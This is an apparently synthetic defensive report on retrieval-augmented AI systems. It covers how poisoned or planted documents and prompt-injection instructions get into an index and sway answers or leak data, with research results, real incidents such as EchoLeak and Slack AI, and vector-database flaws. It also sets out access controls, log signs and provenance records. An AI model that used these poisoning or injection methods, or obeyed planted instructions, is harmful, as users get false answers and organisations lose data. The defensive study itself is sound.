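# Controlling and auditing the document supply of retrieval-augmented AI systems

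## How a retrieval system takes in documents, and what a planted one can do

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a large language model answers each question from passages that the system has just looked up. The model is a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more text. Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) introduced RAG in 2020 to address two weaknesses of language models, as Mu, Hu and colleagues recount in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). The models' knowledge is limited to their training data, and they produce plausible falsehoods about matters that the data covered badly. A RAG system can answer from this morning's price list or a hospital's own protocols, and its operators can update it by changing documents instead of retraining a model.

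The same dependence on outside documents creates a security problem. Anyone who can get a document into the collection can influence the answers without access to the model.

### From source to answer

A retrieval system's knowledge base is the set of documents it can draw on. Before the system can use a document, such as a company's returns page, the document has to go through several steps, together called ingestion. A program fetches the page from its source, and a parser removes the layout, leaving plain text. Another program cuts the text into chunks, the passages that the system will later look up individually. Mu and colleagues note that large chunks bury the main point, while small ones break up the meaning. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers that represents the chunk's meaning, so that texts on similar subjects get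 similar lists. Finally, the system stores each chunk and its embedding in a searchable index, usually in a vector database.

When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and compares the result with the stored embeddings. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a question *q* and a chunk *c*,

cos(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common. The *k* chunks with the highest scores are the top-*k*; most of the experiments below use *k* = 5. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that re-scores a longer list before the final cut. The software then pastes the chosen chunks into the prompt beside the question, and the model writes its answer from them.

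This calculation does not account for whether a chunk is true or who wrote it. Suppose *k* = 2 and a customer asks how many days there are to return a purchase. The index holds a chunk on how to pack and post a return, with a similarity of 0.81, and a chunk that gives the true limit of 30 days, with a similarity of 0.78. Both go into the prompt, and the model answers "30 days". An attacker then adds a chunk that gives the limit as 90 days and scores 0.86. The top two chunks are now the planted one and the packing advice, so the true chunk no longer reaches the model, even though it is still in the index, unaltered.

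In general, a planted chunk gets into the prompt whenever its score beats the *k*-th highest score among the chunks already in the knowledge base (0.78 in the example). The size of the knowledge base matters only if it changes that threshold, so adding a million chunks on other subjects, which score low, would not keep the planted chunk out.

### The two conditions

A poisoned document is one that somebody has planted or altered to change the system's answers. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions for such a document to work. The retrieval condition is that the planted text is among the top-*k* texts retrieved for the attacker's target question. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer when the planted text is its only context. This second condition is somewhat stricter than an attack needs, since two weak texts might together produce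 an answer that neither would produce alone. It is still a workable test, because a text that produces the attacker's answer by itself is more likely to do so alongside other texts.

Zou and colleagues also ran attacks that met only one of the conditions. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions answerable from Wikipedia, texts optimised only to rank high in the search reached the prompt every time but produced the attacker's answer for just 3% of the questions. Texts optimised only to steer the model never reached the prompt, and the attacker's answer appeared for 2% of the questions. In a third comparison, the team inserted fluent false passages without adapting them to the search, and these succeeded for 57% to 100% of the questions, depending on the dataset. A false document is often retrieved simply because it is on the right subject, so a check for signs of technical manipulation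 may find nothing.

### False content, hidden instructions and tampered training data

These attacks plant false statements. A related attack, prompt injection, plants commands that tell the model to ignore its other material or to reply in a set way, and these are sometimes invisible to a person who opens the file. Both reach the model through the same index, but screening for instructions is useful against commands and does little against false statements. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a language model screen texts of both kinds. It caught 95% of the texts with instructions, which reduced that attack's success rate to 6%. It caught only 10% of the texts with false content, and wrongly flagged a fifth of the clean ones.

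An attacker who tampers with training data acts earlier, altering the texts from which a model learns, and the effect stays in the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. Planting a document in an index changes no parameters, as *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. The planted text takes effect at the next matching question and loses that effect once the system stops returning the chunk. Controlling the document supply is worth the trouble mainly because an attacker can do this damage quickly and the system's operator can, in principle, quickly reverse it.

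### How often the attacks work

PoisonedRAG, later published at USENIX Security 2025, reports the standard result. The simulated attacker added five texts for each target question to knowledge bases of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts, but could not read the knowledge base or query the model or the search component. The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions that get the attacker's answer. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model and 100 questions per dataset, it was 97%, 99% and 91% on the three datasets. Across eight models, it stayed between 88% and 99%.

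The attacker had supplied as many texts as the system retrieved per question (five), which explains much of this result. On average, the planted texts filled 89% to 100% of the places, so the model had little other text to draw on.

An attack can succeed with only one planted text per question. When Zhang and colleagues limited PoisonedRAG in this way, it succeeded for 48% to 83% of the questions. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, also plants one text, written as a correction of a supposedly outdated answer. It succeeded for 84% to 98% of the questions on four OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations. The planted text often competes with few passages that support the right answer. Among 50 ordinary questions that the team examined, most had fewer than three such passages in the top five.

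ToxicRAG, from September 2026, also uses one document per question, but with a longer story about why the accepted answer has changed. Lu and colleagues report success rates of 61% to 91%, but on a much easier test bed. Their Natural Questions index held 100 planted passages and only 115 to 127 clean ones. The models were small (4 to 8 billion parameters), each figure comes from a single run, and the model that wrote the planted documents also judged whether they had worked. On Natural Questions, ToxicRAG changed far more answers than the one-text version of PoisonedRAG, even though its planted document ranked first for only 47% of the questions, compared with 90% for PoisonedRAG. A defender who inspects only the top result would therefore miss ToxicRAG's document about half the time.

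These percentages do not carry over from one setting to another. Much of the CorruptRAG team went on to compare 13 attacks on equal terms, and Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, got 62% from PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions where the original paper had 97%. They put the gap down to the model, since PaLM 2 was no longer available and they used GPT-4o-mini. They then enlarged the knowledge base with further passages that gave the correct answers:

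| Attack on Natural Questions | Original knowledge base | More correct passages | Many more correct passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded version | 88% | 50% | 20% |

The decline came largely through the retrieval condition, because the added passages pushed the planted ones out of the top five. Counting on this would be rash, because the reworded CorruptRAG still succeeded for 44% of the questions on the most enlarged version of another dataset. Many private knowledge bases also presumably state a given rule in only one document, which makes them closer to the original datasets than to the enlarged ones. Attacks in the same benchmark were also weaker in multi-turn conversations, where the system rewrites the question before it searches and so misses texts aimed at the original wording.

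*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) reports the widest spread of success rates: 46.7% against GPT-5.3, 93.3% against Llama 4, and 0% on a Wikipedia corpus. All three need careful interpretation. The first two come from 15 scenarios per model, with 7 and 14 successes, and their 95% confidence intervals are about 25% to 70% and about 70% to 99%. Llama 4 is probably more easily swayed than GPT-5.3, but the three models in between, at 53% to 60%, are too close to GPT-5.3 to distinguish from it on this evidence. Thornton also put the planted texts straight into the prompt, so the figures concern only the generation condition. They count replies that contained usable attack instructions, which is a different outcome from a wrong fact.

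The 0% result comes from 25 trials on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia documents. The system retrieved the planted documents in every trial, but Thornton scored the trials as failures because the system also retrieved those documents for harmless questions at a rate of 92% or more, above the 30% limit for a stealthy attack. The result therefore does not show that the corpus kept the attack out.

Elsewhere in the paper, the search method makes a large difference. On 67,941 security questions and answers, 19 of 50 planted pairs reached the top five results when the system searched by embeddings alone, and none did when it also used keyword matching. In a further test on a smaller sample, the attack targeted keywords as well, and all 25 pairs got through. Knowing the target also helps the attacker. In three scenarios on a security vendor's 156,777 documents, texts tuned to another collection were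 never retrieved, while texts tuned to the vendor's collection and embedding model ranked first or second each time. GPT-5.3 is the newest model in any of these studies, so it is unclear how later models would respond.

### Who the attacker might be

All these experiments begin after the attacker has written to the knowledge base. Which controls could have stopped the text depends on how it got there, and four attacker positions cover the possibilities.

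| Position | How the text gets in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider using an open route | Through a channel that accepts text from the public | An edit to a public wiki that the system copies |
| Forger of a source | Under the name of a publisher that the system trusts | A false support page in a company's name |
| Insider with valid rights | Through an account entitled to publish | An employee's false policy page |
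| Editor of an indexed document | As a change to something that has already passed its checks | One altered figure in an approved manual |

Zou and colleagues name Wikipedia editors, operators of malicious websites and company insiders as plausible attackers, and cite an estimate that malicious edits could get into 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. The attacker in the PoisonedRAG figures above knew the exact wording of each target question but not which embedding model the system used. An insider may know which model the company runs, and is well placed to learn how colleagues phrase their questions.

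The experiments measure the fourth position, that of someone who can edit existing documents, least well. All of them add texts to a knowledge base and leave the existing ones unchanged, and Lu and colleagues explicitly rule out changes to existing documents. An editor's task looks easier in theory, because the document already ranks well for its subject and a single change can insert the false statement and remove the true one. The published success rates may well understate what an editor could do.

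### What is known of real attacks

Attackers already do this on the open web, where chatbots search public pages for answers. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability*, from September 2026, fraudsters have been planting false customer-service numbers for 374 well-known brands, including airlines and banks, so that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overview pass them on. Callers reach a professional-sounding call centre that overcharges them. When researchers reported the scam, Google told them that such reports fell outside its vulnerability reward programme, and OpenAI closed the report as not reproducible. The brand count comes from a single security firm, Vigilance Security, and the full extent of the campaign is unknown, as IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* cautions.

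Other cases are closer to pranks or demonstrations, though on live products. An organised Reddit group once got DuckDuckGo's AI summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). The BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes on a blog post that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology reporters, and ChatGPT and Google's AI tools repeated the claim, according to his account, reposted in SoylentNews' *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. He had chosen a subject on which almost nothing else had been written. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* calls such questions "data voids". They fit the benchmark's finding that one false passage has a large effect when few correct passages compete with it.

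All of these are the work of outsiders and forgers, and none of the reports describes an attacker who poisoned a company's private index. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* covers attacks on a related target, the long-term memory that some AI assistants keep between sessions. It quotes David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, who says that most demonstrations have come from researchers and that attackers do not yet use the technique broadly. The lack of reported cases offers little reassurance because, Kasabji adds, such an attack may involve no malware, stolen credentials or compromised account, which conventional security tools look for.

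## Listing the routes into the index and limiting who can write

Whatever position an attacker holds, they need a write path to plant text. A write path is any route, intended or not, by which text can reach the index. Architecture diagrams show planned routes and tend to omit others, such as last year's migration script or the wiki plug-in that imports spreadsheets. A fuller inventory starts from what the index contains and works back to everyone who can change it.

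### From the index back to the writers

1. Count the stored chunks by source. Most ingestion programs store a file name or web address with each chunk. Chunks that lack one, or that carry a source nobody recognises, point to a route that is missing from the diagram.
2. List every account, key and network port that allows a write to the database, including backup restores and administration consoles. Add the people who can change the ingestion program or its settings, since they decide what it stores.
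3. Follow each source upstream. A connector, which is a program that copies documents from another system, may read a shared drive that a second connector fills from a mailbox. Carry on until you reach the people who type the text.
4. At each stage, record who can add, alter or delete text. Take this from the live access settings, with every group expanded into its members, because written policies go out of date. Deletion belongs on the list because a planted passage rises in the ranking when a true one disappears.
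5. Test the result. From the least privileged account on each route, submit a harmless sentence containing a made-up word, and search the index for that word over the next few days. Then delete the sentence.
6. Repeat the exercise whenever somebody adds a connector or changes what an existing one copies.

Some sources have far more writers than their owners would guess. A ticket system accepts text from anyone who can reach its form or email address, and a mailbox connector accepts it from anyone who can email the company. Chat connectors take in whatever guests and contractors post in open channels. Shared drives pass permissions down from folder to folder, so one permissive setting near the top can open thousands of files below it. Visitors to a crawled website may be able to post reviews on it, and a stranger can buy the domain if the owner lets it lapse.

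Agents (assistants that carry out tasks as well as answering) need particular care if they write notes back into the knowledge base. If a user persuades such an agent that the return limit is 90 days, the agent may store that claim as a note, which the next user's search can retrieve. Anyone who can talk to the agent, or whose text it reads, then effectively has write access to the knowledge base.

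Copying between systems adds these groups together. Suppose a document passes through *n* stages on its way to the index, and *W*ᵢ is the set of people and programs that can alter it at stage *i*. The set that can alter what the index receives is

*W* = *W*₁ ∪ *W*₂ ∪ … ∪ *W*ₙ.

Write access to the index is therefore effectively as open as write access to its least restricted upstream source. Strict permissions at a later stage do not shrink *W*; only a check on the text itself can stop content that someone added upstream.

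### An invented help desk

A hypothetical company's help-desk assistant has 500,000 chunks in its index and takes in 1,000 new documents a day from four sources. The inventory also lists a fifth route, which carries no documents on a normal day.

| Route (invented deployment) | New documents a day | Who is supposed to write | Who can write in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy repository | 40 | 6 policy editors | The editors, the repository's administrators, and every wiki user for the pages that import wiki tables |
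| Company wiki | 200 | 3,000 employees | The employees and 150 contractors |
| Customer tickets | 300 | Customers | Anyone who has the help desk's email address |
| Crawled supplier pages | 460 | 80 suppliers | The suppliers, their web agencies, and visitors who can post comments |
| Direct database access | 0 | 2 administrators | Anyone with a copy of the administrator key |

The last two columns differ in every row. In the invented deployment's policy repository, three pages import a price table from the wiki, so 3,150 people can change the prices on those pages even though only six can edit the pages themselves. The chunk count in step 1 also reveals 9,000 chunks with no source, 1.8% of the index. Staff trace them to a script that a developer ran during the pilot with an administrator key that still works.

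In the invented deployment, people outside the company write 760 of the 1,000 daily documents, and only 40 come from a source with a short list of editors. Volume is a weak measure of risk, though, because in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one planted text per question was often enough for an attack to succeed. A single false ticket could do as much harm as a hundred if it answers a question that people ask.

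The simplest way to reduce the number of people who can write to the index is to index less. The invented help desk could leave out customers' own words and keep only the resolution that a support agent writes when closing a ticket. Only support staff, rather than anyone with an email account, could then add text directly by that route. This helps less if agents regularly paste the customer's message into the resolution, which the operator can check by reading a few dozen closed tickets. For the supplier pages, crawling only a fixed list of addresses would exclude comment sections and forums that the crawler would otherwise reach by following links.

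### Three cases in which ordinary permissions were enough

Researchers have shown that in some commercial products, anyone who can post or send ordinary content can also add to the index. Slack AI answers questions from the messages in a company's Slack workspace. In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor showed that anyone with an account in the workspace could post instructions for the model in a public channel that nobody else had joined. When a colleague asked Slack AI about a secret kept in a private channel, the search retrieved both the secret and the planted instructions. The model followed the instructions and produced a link that would send the secret to the attacker if the colleague clicked it.

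The attacker never had access to the private channel. Slack first replied that members can search all public channels by design. It then deployed a patch, without giving technical details, and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker with the rights of an ordinary employee, who can save a file where Copilot for Microsoft 365 will find it. A file containing false business information and a sentence telling the model to prefer that file to others changed the answers that other employees received. Microsoft had no single defect to patch, because an authorised person had saved the file. Much of the remedy is up to the customer, who decides which folders Copilot searches and who can write to them.

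An attacker needed no account to exploit EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot that Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, disclosed in June 2025. An outsider could send an employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the search retrieved the email, and its instructions caused internal data to leave the company without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft listed the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The company fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and reported that no customer had been affected.

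Two of these attacks stole data and ConfusedPilot mainly changed answers, but any of the three routes could be used to insert a false statement. The EchoLeak patch addressed the leak, but outsiders can still send email, so a mailbox connector lets them add text to the index. An operator has to decide separately for each connector whether to allow this, even after the vendor has issued a patch.

### Designing the credentials

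Once operators know the routes, they can use credentials to confine each one to its own part of the index. The basic permissions are for querying, ingesting and administering. The program that answers questions only needs to search, while ingestion programs need to add chunks. Only administrators should be able to create collections (the separate stores within a vector database), manage users and change settings.

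Users send text to the question-answering program all day, so it is the part an outsider can most easily reach and manipulate. If it holds a read-only credential, an attacker who takes control of it cannot plant a document in the index. Many tutorials use one key for everything because that is quick to set up, but the same attacker would then have full access to the index.

Each source should also have its own ingestion credential. The invented help desk would have four ingesters and four collections, one each for policies, wiki pages, tickets and supplier pages. The ticket ingester, which handles text from strangers, could write only to the ticket collection. An attacker who exploited a flaw in its file parser might fill that collection with false tickets but could not alter a policy. Deciding how far to trust each source is a separate task, and provenance records help with it.

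Separate collections offer limited protection if the assistant searches them all together. The ticket credential cannot overwrite a policy chunk that scores 0.78, but a planted ticket that scores 0.86 will still rank above it. Database settings cannot fix this, so the application's search code has to treat the collections differently, for example by searching the policy collection first or by reserving places in the prompt for policy chunks.

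Credentials should also expire. Suppose the invented help desk runs each ingester once an hour and gives it a token valid for 30 minutes. Someone who finds that token in an old log file can't use it, whereas the developer's administrator key from the pilot is still valid months later. Expiry offers less protection against an attacker who controls the ingestion server, because that attacker can request a new token every hour, just as the legitimate program does.

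Permission to add chunks often includes permission to overwrite existing ones, which operators may not expect. Several vector databases use an operation called upsert, which adds an item if its identifier is new and replaces the stored item if it is not. Anyone with a credential that can upsert can therefore replace chunks of documents that have already passed their checks. Where the database allows it, ingesters should have permission to insert but not to update or delete, and a separate job should retire old versions.

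For the most trusted collection, a second person should approve each change before ingestion. In the invented deployment, that means checking 40 policy documents a day, which takes 3 hours and 20 minutes at five minutes each. Extending the rule to all 1,000 documents would take 83 hours of work a day, more than ten full-time staff, so human approval has to be selective. Each approval must apply to one exact version, or the author could get a harmless text approved and edit it afterwards.

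All of these controls fail if someone can write directly to the database. Network rules should let only the ingestion servers reach the ports that accept writes, and people should not hold ingestion keys. Emergencies and migrations will sometimes require direct access. An administrator can then issue a temporary credential, record who used it and why, and later run the new chunks through the usual checks. In the invented deployment, the first step is to revoke the key from the pilot.

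### What the databases permit

The database determines how much of this design an operator can enforce. The table compares five vector databases and PostgreSQL, a general-purpose database that stores embeddings with the pgvector extension. It is based on the vendors' 2025 documentation, but Chroma's row also accounts for flaws that researchers published in 2026. Vendors often revise their access controls, so the operator should check the documentation for the installed version.

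| Database | Login required at first | Narrowest useful write permission | Expiry of credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milvus | No, the operator must turn it on | Insert, delete and search separately, for one collection | User passwords, which the operator must change |
| Qdrant, self-hosted | No | Read, or read and write, for one collection | Signed tokens can carry an expiry time |
| Weaviate, self-hosted | No, anonymous access is on | Create, read, update and delete separately, by collection | Tokens from an outside login service expire, while API keys last |
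| Chroma, self-hosted | No | By action only; it does not reliably confine a user to one collection | Depends on the login system in front of it |
| Pinecone, hosted by the vendor | Yes | Read, or read and write, for a whole project | Keys last until someone deletes them |
| PostgreSQL with pgvector | Depends on the installation | Select, insert, update and delete separately, for one table, with optional rules for rows | Passwords can carry an expiry date |

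Milvus, Weaviate and PostgreSQL come closest to the design because they can let an ingester add to one collection or table but not delete from it. In PostgreSQL, the ingester should not own the table, since owners can change it and ordinarily bypass its row-level security. Qdrant can restrict a token to one collection, but a token that can write there can also delete. Qdrant also signs its tokens with the main API key, so anyone who obtains that key can issue tokens with any permissions.

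To get separate keys for its four collections, the invented help desk would have to put them in separate projects with Pinecone or on separate servers with Chroma. This costs more to run, and the search then has to merge results from several places. A team that has not yet chosen its database should weigh the permission scheme along with search speed and price, because changing databases later means ingesting all 500,000 chunks again.

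### Open databases

A permission scheme has no effect if the database doesn't require a login. In April 2025, the security firm UpGuard (2025) searched the internet for Chroma databases and reached 1,170. It requested a list of each database's collections and then their contents, and 406 databases (35%) returned data without a login. The rest returned an authentication error or held nothing. According to Chroma's documentation at the time, authentication was off by default and operators had to enable it.

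The scan tested only whether the 406 databases were readable. Most were probably writable too, because a Chroma server with no authentication cannot refuse anonymous writes. In a separate demonstration, UpGuard uploaded misleading documents to a Chroma database, removed correct ones, and replaced others with text that sent users to an attacker's site.

Few of the 406 databases seem to have supported an important service, and UpGuard judged that most were simple experiments with little unique data. Others held live material, including property details for apartment and hotel rentals in and around India and an e-commerce service's customer-support chat logs. Text planted in such databases could reach real customers.

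Operators also leave databases other than Chroma open. Orca Security, which sells cloud-security software, found Weaviate and Milvus databases online with no authentication, but doesn't say how many. One held a company's support tickets, including passwords that customers had sent to the support team. The passwords still worked, and Orca's researchers used them to log in to customer accounts on other platforms. If a ticket contains a password for the wiki or shared drive that supplies the documents, someone who can read the index can use that password to add documents to it. Removing passwords before ingestion therefore protects the index as well as the customers.

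### Chroma's flaws

Turning on the login does not fully protect Chroma's Python server. Tonglet (2026), in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, describes a flaw, CVE-2026-45829, that lets a stranger run programs on the server without logging in. A request to create a collection can name an embedding model on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and tell the server to run the model's code. The server downloads the model and runs this code before checking the login. By the time it refuses the request, the attacker controls the server process and can reach everything stored on its disk, along with any keys the process holds.

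Tonglet, of the security firm HiddenLayer, published the flaw on 18 May 2026. It affects the Python server from version 1.0.0 onwards, and he found it unpatched in version 1.5.8. A day later Lammerts (2026), in *CVE-2026-45829*, found that the attack still worked on version 1.5.9, the newest at the time, with the login turned on. Glexia's (2026) copy of the official record lists every version from 1.0.0 onwards as affected. Red Hat updated that record on 15 July, but the list of versions dates from 18 May, so the update is not evidence that anyone had tested a newer release. An operator should assume that a Python server is vulnerable unless Chroma's release notes name a fix.

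The maintainers had plenty of warning about the flaw. HiddenLayer dates its first report to 17 February 2026, while Lammerts dates it to 28 November 2025. According to Orca Security, an independent researcher reported the flaw in November and HiddenLayer reported it separately in February, which likely explains the difference.

*CVE-2026-45829 Detail* (2026), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, attributes the flaw's severity score of 10.0, the maximum, to HiddenLayer and gives no assessment of its own. The number of vulnerable servers is less certain. Tonglet found that 73% of the Chroma servers visible on the internet ran version 1.0.0 or later, and Orca describes that share as running vulnerable versions. However, many of those servers may be safe from this attack, because since 1.0.0 the standard start command and the official container images have used a Chroma server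 written in Rust, which does not have the flaw. As of 19 May, Lammerts found no entry for the flaw in the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

Both researchers recommend moving to the Rust server. An operator who has to keep the Python server should put a proxy in front of it that checks logins before passing on any request, because Chroma's own check comes too late. Lammerts also advises blocking the server's connections to Hugging Face if it does not need models from there. That blocks the easy form of the attack, but not one that uses a model file already on the server. Moving to Rust can also leave a server without a login, because Chroma's migration notes for version 1.0 announced the end of its built-in authentication, so the Rust server needs a proxy too.

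The Rust server also fails to separate the data of different tenants (customers or departments). In HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026), Tonglet reports that any logged-in user who knows a collection's identifier can read, change or delete its contents, whichever tenant it belongs to, because the server looks up the collection by its identifier alone. This flaw, CVE-2026-8828, affects the Rust server from version 1.0.0. Its counterpart in the Python server, CVE-2026-45830, goes back to version 0.4.17, and *CVE-2026-45830* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, lists no fixed version. The identifiers are long and hard to guess, but they appear in logs and settings, so an operator should not treat them as secrets.

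The Python server's roles have a related weakness. According to HiddenLayer's *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026), the built-in role system checks whether a user may perform an action, such as adding data, but never checks where. This server therefore cannot separate collections by trust. In the invented deployment, a ticket ingester with permission to write could also write to the policies. The check on actions does work, so the question-answering program can still have a role that only reads.

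HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-45833, that lets any user with permission to change a collection's settings make the Python server load a malicious model and run its code. Because this permission amounts to control of the server, no ingester should have it. A proxy that checks logins will not prevent the attack, because the attacker already has a valid login.

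### An unguarded port in Milvus and a leaked Qdrant key

Milvus has one of the most fine-grained permission schemes in the comparison, but for a time an attacker could bypass it through a different port. OSV's *GHSA-7ppg-37fh-vcr6* (2026), published on 11 February, describes this flaw, CVE-2026-26190. Milvus exposed all its data operations on port 9091, which is meant for monitoring, and required no login there even when the operator had turned on authentication for the main ports. Anyone who could reach the port could insert or delete data, create users and change passwords. A debugging function on the same port accepted a well-known default password.

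Versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 fix the flaw, but port 9091 still needs a firewall rule. OSV's *CVE-2026-69111* describes a later flaw, in versions up to 2.6.22 and in 3.0.0, that lets someone shut down parts of Milvus through the port without logging in. It doesn't allow writes, but it is the second flaw in which the port skipped the login check. Operators who upgraded after February should also review the list of users, because any account an attacker created earlier would remain after the upgrade.

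In the AnythingLLM case, the database's own login worked, but the application in front of it leaked the key. AnythingLLM lets users chat with a collection of documents, which it can store in the Qdrant database. NVD's *CVE-2026-24477 Detail*, published on 26 January 2026, explains that versions before 1.10.0 could show the Qdrant key in plain text to people who had not logged in. The key gave full read and write access to the database. By April, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had noted in MITRE's record of the vulnerability that working attack code existed and attackers could automate the attack.

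The official severity score does not reflect the risk of poisoning. GitHub rated the flaw 8.7 out of 10 based only on lost confidentiality and recorded no effect on data integrity, even though the description mentions write access. A security team that searches for integrity flaws would miss this one. Upgrading to 1.10.0 stops the leak, but a key that someone has already copied will still work, so the operator also needs to replace the key in Qdrant.

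### What the failures look like in logs

In most of these attacks, each request looks ordinary on its own. The operator can detect the attack by comparing the requests with what the ingestion programs were doing at the time.

| Failure | Signs | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Open database | Requests from unfamiliar addresses that list all collections and then read each one; any write that does not come from an ingestion server | Firewall or proxy log |
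| CVE-2026-45829 (Chroma) | Failed requests to create a collection; connections to Hugging Face that no ingestion job started; new folders of downloaded model code | Server log, outbound traffic, the server's disk |
| Chroma's tenant flaws | A successful request in which the collection belongs to a different tenant from the user | Server or proxy log, checked against a list of who owns each collection |
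| CVE-2026-45833 (Chroma) | A change to a collection's embedding settings outside planned maintenance | Server or proxy log |
| CVE-2026-26190 (Milvus) | Data or user operations on port 9091; new users that no administrator created | Firewall log, list of users |
| CVE-2026-24477 (AnythingLLM) | Use of the correct Qdrant key from an address other than the AnythingLLM server | Qdrant or proxy log |

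Signs that CVE-2026-45829 has been exploited are easy to dismiss because the attacker's request appears to fail. Tonglet reports that the server returns status code 500 (internal error). Lammerts's summary gives 403 (access refused), although his own test returned 500 because his model lacked some of its files. Log searches should therefore cover both codes. Developers would normally receive a burst of 500s on collection creation as a bug report, so they need to know that it can also mean a break-in.

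For the tenant flaws, operators cannot rely on the tenant named in the request as evidence, because the server ignores it when looking up the collection. They have to compare the collection's identifier with a separate list of owners. Chroma's Python server logs the user, action and collection for every permission decision, but only at debug level, which most operators turn off in production. On the server's older API endpoints, the permission check receives no tenant (HiddenLayer, 2026), so those log lines cannot include one.

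Using the leaked Qdrant key causes no error in the database because the key is valid. The main clue is the address a request comes from, which helps only if the operator knows which addresses the key should be used from. The invented help desk has one credential per source, so it could also notice its ticket key being used outside the hourly run.

These logs should go to a separate machine as the server writes them. An attacker who can run programs on the database server can also delete its log files. In the case of CVE-2026-45829, that would remove the record of the failed request that revealed the attack.

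## Recording where each document came from and when

Access controls limit who can add text to an index, but an operator also needs to know where each stored chunk came from to judge or remove it. The invented help desk has 9,000 chunks with no recorded source. If one of them gives a 90-day return limit, staff cannot tell whether a policy editor, a supplier or a stranger wrote it, and they cannot find what else that writer added. The ingestion program has most of this information about a document for the few seconds it spends processing it, and a provenance record saves it.

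### The record, field by field

The table shows one record from the invented deployment, for the page that sets the return limit.

| Field | Value in the invented record | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Document | returns-policy | Links all versions of the page |
| Source | Policy repository, page /returns | Identifies the system and the address within it |
| Source version | 41 | Separates this text from earlier and later ones |
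| Author | M. Ortiz, confirmed by repository login | Identifies the writer, and how the system knows |
| Ingesting identity | policy-ingester | Identifies the credential that wrote to the index |
| Batch | policy-2026-10-05-0900 | Links documents from the same run |
| Content hash | 7c1e…a94b (file), 03d8…61fe (text) | Reveals later changes |
| Parser version | 3.2.0 | Explains differences in the extracted text |
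| Embedding-model version | embed-2026-03 | Shows which embeddings are comparable |
| Parent document | None | Links to any document that this one came from |

Each document's record should have separate fields for the author, the source and the ingesting identity instead of a single "owner" field. The author wrote the text, the source is the system that supplied it, and the ingesting identity is the credential that put it in the index. For a customer ticket, the only evidence of authorship may be an email's From line, which the sender can forge, so the record should also include how the system confirmed the author, or "not confirmed" if it didn't.

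*RAGtrap* (Kapelinski and Kreutz, 2026) describes a prototype that signs a record for every chunk. It also separates a supplier's stable name from the page's address. Two pages on one compromised domain share a name, so an operator who distrusts one can find the other.

Recording the parser and embedding-model versions helps prevent false alarms. A new parser may extract slightly different text from an unchanged file, which changes the text's hash even though nobody edited the document. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so a valid chunk can drop out of the search results after a partial upgrade.

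The parent field is empty here because the ingester fetched the returns page directly. An attachment's parent is its email, and the parents of an agent's note are the passages the agent read. The three invented policy pages that import the wiki's price table need that table as a parent. Otherwise, the prices would appear in their records to come from the policy editors, when any wiki user can change them.

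Every chunk inherits the record of its document. The invented returns page produces four chunks. The one that contains the 30-day limit has its own identifier (returns-policy/41/3), its own hash and a link to the page's record, which supplies the source, author, batch and other fields. The ingestion program can copy these inherited fields onto each chunk. This lets the database filter by source during a search, but anyone who can edit the chunk can usually edit the copies too. A sensible compromise is to copy only the fields that the search uses and keep the full records in a separate store, where ingesters can add records but not change them. RAGtrap's records take 575 bytes each, so full records for all 500,000 chunks of the invented help desk would need about 288 MB.

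### Five times that are easy to confuse

The only date RAGtrap records for a document is when it was ingested. An investigation usually needs more dates, because a document passes through several events and different parties control the dates of those events.

| Time | Invented returns page | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Date the document claims | 1 October 2026 | Whoever wrote the text |
| Last change at the source | 5 October, 08:41 | The source system, and often its users |
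| Fetch | 5 October, 09:00 | The operator's ingestion program |
| Check completed | 5 October, 09:06 | The operator's checking program |
| First visibility | 5 October, 09:07 | The operator's index |

Suppose this page had been planted, and staff removed it at 14:00. They would need to review the answers given between 09:07 and 14:00. Counting from the last change at the source would add only 26 minutes here, but it could add weeks for a website that the crawler seldom visits. In a system that makes documents visible before their checks finish, unchecked text could reach users from the time a document becomes visible until its checks are done.

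The claimed date must never decide which document counts as current, because an attacker can type any date. Suppose a visitor's comment on a crawled supplier page gives a 90-day limit and carries a date in December. A system that treats the newest document as current would choose the comment over the policy, and a clean-up job might delete the policy as outdated. CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG both present the false answer as a recent correction, so this rule would make both attacks more effective. Claimed dates also mislead when there is no attack, because some templates print today's date on every page, and a policy published in October may take effect in January.

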